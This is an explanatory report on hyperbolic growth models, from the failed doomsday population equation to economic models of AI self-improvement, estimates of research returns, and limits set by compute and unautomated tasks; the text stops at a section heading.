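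Demographers call the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Deaths fall first, and the population grows fast until births follow. Ediev attributes most of the rapid growth of recent centuries to falling mortality, especially among children. A falling death rate can raise the growth rate only for a while, because deaths cannot drop below zero. In the early 1960s the world had about 35 births a year for every thousand people. At that birth rate the population could not have grown by more than 3.5 percent a year even if nobody had died. The growth rate in the doomsday equation passes 3.5 percent in about 1998, so hyperbolic growth could not have continued past then at that birth rate, nearly thirty years before the predicted infinity. It ended sooner because parents had fewer children.

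A demographer could have done this calculation in 1960. It needs only the birth rate and gives a much tighter limit than t_c, although it still misses the actual turn by 35 years. To predict the turn itself, she would have had to forecast how many children families would want. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere want about two children, and says that von Foerster's "peoplo-stat" was already built in. Cohen told Gibbs more bluntly that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing smaller families.

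The turn came so early because the brake was falling fertility, which depended mainly on income, education and contraception. The doomsday equation includes none of these factors. A brake that depended on population size, like the ceiling K in the earlier example, would have let the growth rate rise until close to the critical time.

### One hyperbola or several phases

Johansen and Sornette report that the economist Robin Hanson instead describes world output since prehistoric times as the sum of three exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson also plotted output against the time left until 2050 on logarithmic scales. The points lay close to a straight line, as they would for a hyperbola, with bumps where one phase gave way to the next.

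Hanson's account has no singularity, because a sum of exponentials is finite on every date. Dramatic changes of regime still occur, but the start of the next phase can't be predicted from the growth within the current one. In an example from Birchenall that fits this view, an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the Neolithic, the age of early farming, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

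Ancient population estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter. The doomsday equation gives 95 million people for the year 0, while Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of about 300 million, and published estimates range from roughly 170 to 400 million. Von Foerster and his students reported that the equation typically deviated by only 7 percent from their 24 estimates, so they must have used a much lower figure for antiquity. With 300 million, the equation fits only the last few centuries, which agrees with Ediev's range and with Yakovenko's finding that hyperbolic growth began in about 1700. Yakovenko attributes its start to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

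Johansen and Sornette's series has just four values for the first fifteen centuries, at the years 0, 1000, 1250 and 1500. They note that figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model. Such a model smooths over plagues and wars, so a smooth curve will fit its output well. The period with direct measurements is short and contains one acceleration followed by one slowdown.

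### What the critical time got right and wrong

Population growth did change regime before 2026, but any limit on human numbers guaranteed that, so the correct part of the forecast carried little information. Growth had peaked some thirty years before Johansen and Sornette's paper, so they did not predict the change either. They interpreted the slowdown as the start of a larger transition in about 2050.

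Rounding off the singularity doesn't correct its predicted date. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, about 60 years before von Foerster's critical time and nearly 90 before 2052. The United Nations' 2024 projections, as IBTimes UK reports them, put the peak of the population itself much later than either date. In these projections, it rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to roughly 10.3 billion some sixty years later, then shrinks a little towards 2100. The transition would then last some 120 years, with nothing special happening in the middle.

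The predictions were also wrong about the character of the change. Von Foerster and his students warned of crushing density, and Johansen and Sornette's possible futures included a severe recession, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets. They did mention falling fertility in rich countries, but as a sign that the critical region had begun, not as the whole change. The actual change was milder than any of these, because parents had smaller families while incomes and life expectancy rose. Low birth rates also cause problems, such as ageing populations and a shortage of workers, but these are the opposite of the problems the equation suggested.

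Birchenall warns against making the same mistake in reverse. Birth rates need not keep falling, just as the growth rate that was rising in 1960 did not rise indefinitely. As a parody, he extended Japan's present natural decline of 0.77 percent a year to the whole world and found that the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. A steady decline at that rate would still leave about two million people on that date, so his calculation must include another assumption.

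### Replacing people with machines

The writer Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that population also explains why the economy stopped accelerating. The world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for millennia, on a path to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but it stopped shrinking in about 1960. In the old regime, wealth produced more food, which supported more people, some of whom had ideas. In the industrial regime, much of the wealth goes into machines instead. A tractor does the work of many farmers but can't invent anything, so having more machines doesn't speed up the growth of ideas.

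Alexander concluded that AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do research, wealth can buy more computers to do research, and that research can produce more wealth. The number of researchers could then increase without waiting for children to grow up. Hyperbolic growth could resume until some other bottleneck stopped it.

Johansen and Sornette had already worked out a general condition for this. Suppose the number of people is fixed and new knowledge appears at a rate proportional to A^θK^β, where A is existing knowledge and K is now capital, the stock of machines and equipment. The exponent θ measures how much old ideas help with finding new ones, and β how much equipment helps. If capital in turn grows with output, the model has a finite-time singularity when θ + β is above 1, even if neither exponent exceeds 1 alone.

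Capital has grown enormously since 1960, but world economic growth has not sped up. This suggests that θ + β has been at or below 1, or too slightly above 1 for the effect to be detectable. Alexander, in effect, argues that AI would raise β, because machines would do the thinking as well as the measuring and calculating.

Alexander plotted doubling times against the number of years before 2020, a date he picked for convenience. As one reader objected, moving the origin to 2050 or 2100 lets a straight line pass close to the recent points too, so the apparent break in 1960 is partly a product of the scale. Population growth did stop accelerating in the 1960s, however the data are plotted. But the claim that AI can replace the missing researchers was a conjecture in 2019, and population data can't test it. Birchenall, quoted in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, applies the lesson of 1960 to AI, saying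 that the present pace of progress may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth.

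## How models of AI self-improvement reach a singularity

The argument that machines could take over the research that improves them is more than fifty years older than Alexander's essay. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

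Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but it doesn't determine how large the improvements will be, so "unquestionably" is too strong. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, the machines would get better forever, but their total improvement would always be less than twice the first improvement.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of k new neutrons, so the reaction would die out if k was below 1 and grow if k was above 1. Fermi raised k to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. He could do this safely because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has a comparable understanding of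 how hard it is to improve a thinking machine.

The chain reaction in a reactor with k above 1 grows only exponentially, because k and the time between fissions stay the same. A singularity requires the relative growth rate to rise.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

The physicist and AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff wrote equations in which the growth rate rises. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, credits him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve in two years, and the savings would buy more artificial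 scientists.

Let c be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be a constant rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then

dc/dt = Rx and dx/dt = acx

where a = 0.173 makes x double every four years as long as c is 1. Eliminating x gives

dc/dt = R + (a/2)(c² − 1)

When c is large, the c² term dominates, so growth becomes hyperbolic with ε = 1. Solomonoff set R at 0.1, so it would take ten years at the starting prices to buy a machine equal to the human community. With this value, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens this time to less than five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to about 21 years.

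He also estimated a start date. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost 10 million dollars, so 10,000 such machines would cost 100 billion. Falling prices would reduce this to 100 million dollars by 2025. On that schedule, the model reaches infinity in about 2036, if somebody has by then worked out how to make the machines think.

Solomonoff did not expect growth to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and he identified the weakest part of his own as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. That had depended on engineers finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure that they would find more. He still thought the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, a level his equation reaches only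 about six weeks before infinity.

A more serious problem is Solomonoff's assumption that a fixed number of researchers could always double computing power in the same time, however advanced the chips had become. In practice, keeping chips improving at a steady rate has taken more and more researchers, and the same is true in other industries, including agriculture.

### A singularity without an infinity

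The word "singularity" became popular in a different sense. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) used it for the creation of intelligence greater than human, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", so his singularity is a change of regime by definition. He gave no equation and described the growth as an "exponential runaway", though exponential growth has no critical time.

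Vinge cited a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which Stanislaw Ulam reported in the 1950s, that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann's remark is closer to Sornette's reading, because the acceleration itself suggests that something must change. But the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) complains that models like Johansen and Sornette's had made almost no impression on people writing about the technological singularity.

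Vinge's version has no growth law, so it avoids the difficulties of fitting a critical time but also cannot derive one. His dates rest instead on when computers would match the brain and on his belief that superhuman machines would follow.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who made the term famous, wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that growth rates would become extreme but stay finite. He derived hyperbolic equations in the book's appendix but dismissed them because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter. Ord recounts that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred the equation dx/dt = kx log x, whose solutions stay finite at all times.

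One can justify Kurzweil's equation by supposing that x is the number of AI researchers and that each becomes more productive in proportion to log x because they learn a little from one another. Total output is then proportional to x log x. However, the finiteness of the world is a poor reason to choose this equation, because it also conflicts with a finite world. Under it, a quantity that starts at 2 exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe after nine squarings. Every equation of unlimited growth eventually runs into this conflict, which shows that the equation will fail but gives no reason to prefer one growth law to another in the range where both are possible.

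The computer scientist Ed Felten makes a broader objection in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. He knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and says that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Population once grew by about 0.001 percent a year, and later by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. Christiano is right about the history, but it also includes the slowdown of the 1960s. He accepts that growth rates cannot rise forever, and asks whether they could reach 10 or 100 percent a year first.

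### The research equation

Modern models add the diminishing returns that Solomonoff left out. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances. If β is 0, each researcher adds a constant percentage to A per year, as in Solomonoff's equation. If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers adds a smaller and smaller percentage, and when β is 0.5, A eventually grows only as the square of time.

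In Jones's model, steady progress therefore needs a growing number of researchers. AI could supply them. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute, and let C be the compute available for running AI researchers. If new software can do the same work with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When AI does all the research, the amount of labour is

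L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Software efficiency now appears twice on the right. It contributes λ by adding researchers and takes away β by making ideas harder to find. If C is constant, this is the hyperbolic growth equation with ε = λ − β, so A becomes infinite at a finite date whenever λ is greater than β. The condition is usually written in terms of the returns to software research,

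r = λ/β

If cumulative research input doubles during a period of steady growth, software efficiency doubles r times. A blow-up needs r above 1.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2 and the growth exponent is 1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so ε is 0.1. If software efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research, its initial growth rate is ln 3, or about 1.10 per year, and the critical time is 1/(0.1 × 1.10), or about 9.1 years, away. If the two exponents swap values, r falls to 0.83 and the growth rate keeps falling forever. The table shows software efficiency as a multiple of its starting value.

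| Years elapsed | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 55 | 27 | 17 |
| 5 | 2,900 | 243 | 80 |
| 9 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 19,683 | 970 |

After a year, the highest figure is about 13 percent above the lowest, much less than the gap between published estimates of yearly software progress. By year nine, one figure is about to become infinite, while another has less than doubled in the past year.

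Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in this example, while most of the literature uses it for λ/β, which is 1.2. The two are easy to confuse because they exceed 1 under exactly the same condition, but they give different critical times.

Ord also points out that this equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, in which a growing number of AI researchers of the same ability work on the same chips. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also make themselves more intelligent. Vinge had questioned the value of sheer quantity in 1993, asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. If some research problems need an ability that the AI systems lack, more copies won't solve them, and λ would drop towards zero when the other problems ran out.

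### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that on a path of steady growth

r = (growth rate of software efficiency)/(growth rate of research input)

Software efficiency here usually means the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

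Research input combines people and compute, each weighted by its share of spending. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, and researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute for research grew as fast as the stock of chips, these figures imply that research input roughly tripled each year. Combined with this growth rate, each estimate of software progress implies a value of r.

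| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, a 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, a 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

(Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, before its developers train it for particular uses.)

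The threshold of 1 lies in the middle of the range, so we cannot tell from these data whether a blow-up is possible. The data are also rough, because staff counts include people who do no research and the companies have not published how much compute they spend on running AI systems for research. The estimates mostly measure the compute needed for training, whereas the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the compute needed to run them, which has fallen at a similar but not identical rate.

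Other methods have the same difficulty. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed the statistical methods in 2024, with software among their case studies, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the evidence on AI software in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that both studies find β to be above zero, which means that software progress would slow down if research labour stayed fixed. This doesn't determine whether r is above 1, which also depends on λ. For their 2025 simulations of an explosion, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median r of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is close to the range in the table and extends well below 1.

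Historical estimates of r come from a period when the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together, so they reflect the combined effect of both. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour would multiply while compute stayed roughly fixed, which has never happened. If researchers need more compute for experiments as their numbers grow, the historical r overstates what labour alone can do.

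### How strong the loop is today

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all of the research, which it does not yet do. Good and many later writers treated full automation as enough for an explosion, but it isn't enough if r is below 1. Before full automation, the loop has an intermediate strength. Cunningham and colleagues write it as a product of three numbers:

r × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to software efficiency)

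A response here is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. If AI did all the research and its labour equalled CA, the product of the last two responses would be 1, and the condition would reduce to r > 1. While people still do much of the work, improving the model increases total research effort less than proportionally.

If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates even with fixed numbers of people and chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate the product using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. By their figures, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They calculate a gain of about 9 percent per point from reports of how much AI has helped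 engineers since the appearance of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. Over ten points, a gain of 9 percent per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, while a gain of 15 percent would make it about four times as productive.

The loop therefore has about 60 percent of the strength needed for a singularity, but it can still speed up research a great deal. Every 1 percent of progress from other sources leads to a further 0.6 percent through AI, which leads to another 0.36 percent, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … is 2.5, so if the strength stayed at 0.6, progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast as with the other sources alone. At a strength of 0.8 the factor would be 5, and at 1 the sum would have no limit.

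Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as back-of-the-envelope. They do not rule out that the loop will become self-sustaining soon, because the gain per point has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain because it is inversely proportional to r. Doubling their assumed value of r alone would lower the threshold to 7.5 percent, which the loop would already exceed. On this evidence, the loop is probably not self-sustaining now, but we can't tell how far it is from becoming so.

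They ask AI companies to publish three things that would narrow the uncertainty: how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders can currently only infer most of these.

### Several loops at once

The research loop does not have to reach a strength of 1 by itself, because better AI also raises income, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and the economist Anton Korinek give a general condition for growth in which several technologies feed one another. Cunningham and colleagues build on it.

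A case with two technologies, X and Y, shows how the condition works. Suppose that

dX/dt = X^0.5 Y^0.6 and dY/dt = Y^0.5 X^0.6

If Y stays constant, X grows ever more slowly in percentage terms, because its own exponent is 0.5. The same is true of Y if X stays constant. But if X and Y start out equal, they stay equal, and each grows at a rate proportional to X^(0.5+0.6) = X^1.1, so both reach infinity in a finite time.

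For unequal technologies, the exponents form a matrix with a row for each technology that grows and a column for each that contributes. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue, 1.1 in the example, is the overall exponent when all the technologies grow in step. Johansen and Sornette's 2001 condition, that knowledge and capital produce a singularity if θ + β is above 1, is a special case.

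Cunningham and colleagues apply the rule to AI by adding the strengths of the loops. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops would need to contribute more than 0.4 for the total to pass 1. The researchers leave the economic loops out of their estimate, partly because they expect those loops to be slower. New software can be in use within weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build. The economic loops could therefore make the equations blow up without the sudden event that people usually associate with an intelligence explosion.

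### Which quantity goes to infinity

Even if the condition holds and the equation stays accurate, the meaning of a blow-up depends on what A measures. In Ord's example, a machine's time between failures becomes infinite when it reaches 100 percent reliability. A close counterpart in AI research is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

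Suppose that an AI system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of such work.

| Failures per hour | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 hours | 90.5% |
| 0.01 | 69 hours | 99.0% |
| 0.001 | 690 hours | 99.9% |
| 0 | Infinite | 100% |

An infinite horizon would mean that the system never fails at the kinds of task tested. Ord notes that it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system could do much harder tasks or use far less compute. He also doubts that such a measure could drive a blow-up, since doing longer tasks doesn't necessarily make each round of improvement faster.

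Software efficiency has a similar weakness. Unlimited efficiency would amount to unlimited compute, but current methods might not be able to use that compute to make models good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. On other problems, performance may level off however much compute is available. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to accelerate for the research loop to sustain itself.

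They give a more extreme case, in which an infinity in one part barely affects the whole. Suppose that training a model takes two steps and AI can speed up only one of them. The compute costs of the steps add up, so total efficiency A depends on the efficiencies A₁ and A₂ of the steps as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two steps start out using equal resources and A₂ becomes infinite, the second step no longer uses any and total efficiency doubles. The equation for A₂ has a singularity, but anyone who uses the model sees only this doubling. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of research much more than others.

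Some changes of measure, such as taking the logarithm, leave a blow-up in place but can remove an acceleration. Ord's e^(0.05t²) grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm, 0.05t², grows more slowly than exponentially. Elo scores in chess are also logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. When a chess program's Elo score rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, so its progress can be described as either linear or exponential. Whether AI progress appears to accelerate may therefore depend on the scale used to measure it.

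### Whether the modellers expect the infinity

Researchers who write these equations today agree with Solomonoff that the equations will break down. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, but they test for a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration. They stress that the strength of the feedback loop can change, so acceleration that sustains itself today need not continue. Ord defends the equations on the grounds that a model can be good over a limited range. If AI progress levels off only after growing by many orders of magnitude, a hyperbola might describe a short period and still cover most of the growth.

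Genewein and colleagues write that in finite natural systems, frictions typically slow growth "far before hitting the singularity", so that it follows an S-shaped curve. They add that the point at which this happens in AI research is unknown. When ε is small, growth can slow long before the critical time. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a ceiling at a hundred times the starting efficiency would end the growth after little more than a third of the predicted time.

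## Compute and experiments as a limit on speed

In the research equation, compute is used only to run AI researchers. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a researcher thinks of a better way to order the training data, for example, she can rarely tell from theory whether it helps, so she trains one model with the change and one without it, and compares the two. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of models that it released, and the rest for experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, most of them may have no compute to test their ideas.

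### The most that extra labour can do

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be research labour, human and artificial, and let K be the compute available for experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. Research input R, which now takes the place of labour in the research equation, is

R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α is between 0 and 1, and at the start, 1 percent more labour raises R by α percent. The number ρ, which can't exceed 1, measures how easily labour replaces compute. At ρ = 1, R is a weighted sum of the two. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes R = L^α K^(1−α). Economists call the inputs substitutes if ρ is above zero and complements if it is below zero. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

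Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, just as 1/L does when ρ is −1. Only the compute term remains, so research input can never exceed

(1 − α)^(1/ρ)

| ρ | σ | Ceiling on R if α = 1/2 | Ceiling on R if α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Setting the weight α to one half is a convenient assumption. If companies minimise their costs, α equals the share of research spending that goes on salaries, which is closer to 1/3 by the earlier estimate. Duplicated work lowers the maximum speed of progress further. With λ = 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research input makes software improve only 8 times as fast.

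Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon fizzle out. It cited an estimate from American manufacturing of σ = 0.7, or ρ of about −0.4. At that value, even an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers would raise research input less than sixfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whichever input is abundant, which moves ρ closer to zero.

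These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't establish another value. Forethought's own guess is between −0.2 and 0, largely because, after talking to AI researchers, it judges a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. It adds that the exact value within this range hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold is too high, because by the same formula with α = 1/2, a thousandfold rise in labour raises research input 31.6-fold at ρ = 0 but only 10.4-fold at ρ = −0.2.

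### How the ceiling ends the divergence

With R in place of labour, the growth rate of software efficiency A is

(dA/dt)/A = δR^λ/A^β

When AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A. Better software therefore raises both R, which speeds up growth, and A^β, which slows it. Once R approaches its ceiling, only the slowing effect remains, so the growth rate falls towards zero. A then grows as t^(1/β), which is finite at every date.

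Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a blow-up can still happen with compute fixed. In this report's notation, their conditions are:

| Labour and compute are | Condition for a blow-up |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (ρ above 0) | λ > β, or r > 1 |
| In between (ρ = 0) | αλ > β, or r > 1/α |
| Complements (ρ below 0) | β < 0 |

If the inputs are substitutes, R eventually grows in proportion to labour, so the familiar condition r > 1 applies again. If they are complements, a blow-up requires ideas to get easier to find. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would also set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

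The case in between has no ceiling, but with α = 1/3 it still requires r to exceed 3. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a survey of the debate, reports central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Multiplying these by α gives 0.4 to 0.6, below the required 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also conclude that allowing for compute pushes the effective return below 1.

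The table shows how a ceiling affects growth that would otherwise explode. It gives the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value in a favourable case with λ = 0.6, β = 0.2 and α = 1/2, so r = 3.

| Software efficiency (start = 1) | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 2.51 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.98 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

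If software efficiency is tripling each year at the start, it reaches infinity after 9.1 years at ρ = 0. At ρ = −0.2 the growth rate peaks 19 percent above its starting value, when efficiency has grown 32-fold. By then research input has risen 4.2-fold, far below its ceiling of 32-fold, so growth stops accelerating long before extra labour stops being useful. A millionfold gain in efficiency takes 6.8 years at ρ = 0, about 15 years at −0.2 and about 26 years at −0.4.

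### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour can hold back research in the same way, if AI can do some research tasks but not others. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this problem for the whole economy in 2017. Rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain overall growth while other essential tasks improve slowly, because the slow tasks account for a growing share of total cost. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones therefore emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

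Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies their model to AI research. Suppose that AI can do a share a of the tasks at no cost, and people concentrate on the rest. Compared with people working alone, research input can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how easily one research task replaces another.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
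|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 134,000 |

This ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli shows that an explosion can therefore begin, and even continue to a blow-up, without AI ever doing all of the research. This requires each doubling of cumulative research input to more than double both the ceiling and the efficiency with which AI does its tasks. Both are needed because greater efficiency still leaves the human tasks as a bottleneck, and automation without it spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

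Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, to estimate how fast the ceiling rises. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software. From this and the spread of lengths among the 96 tasks in METR's tests, he finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. With his central estimates, doubling research input raises the ceiling about 11-fold but efficiency only 2.1-fold. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs he drew, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the combinations, which is the more robust result.

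The optimistic finding about automation assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. A short task might remain unautomated for another reason, such as a company requiring a person to approve each large training run. If such tasks permanently made up 1 percent of research, the last row of the table would give a fixed ceiling, and the divergence would end there. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. An experiment resembles a task that remains unautomated, because AI getting better at thinking doesn't free up the chips the experiment uses.

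### Evidence from AI companies' budgets

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers and compute replace each other. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible uses more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the size of that shift reveals σ:

log(K/L) = σ log(w/q) + constant

Here L is the number of employees, w their wage and q the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per person. They estimate σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

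Whitfill and Wu then measured the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of research compute. As those models grow, an experiment has to grow too if it is to show what will work on them. If compute becomes half as expensive but each experiment needs ten times as much, an experiment becomes five times as expensive. With this change, σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

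| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. The bottom entry in the middle column is an exception, because an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which implies weak complements. With α = 1/2, that elasticity would cap research input at about 325, though the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out an elasticity of 1.

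The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's compute went to experiments that year implies a ratio of nine to one. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant. But a constant ratio also implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and that number is the quantity that matters in the alternative version. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make its result "badly wrong". The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so that version's near-perfect fit (it accounts for 98 percent of the variation) is partly automatic.

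The first version has a different problem, which is that compute prices fell and spending on compute rose throughout the decade, and both could have happened without any substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and the 2026 survey still describes the evidence on compute as "mixed".

A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose this test, a cheaper version that uses AI labour, and a survey of managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a setting for the version with AI labour. An AI agent pays for every training run and test from a research budget, and has to stop when the money runs out, even in the middle of a run. Researchers can change the budget while keeping everything else the same.

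### Cheaper, smaller and better-chosen experiments

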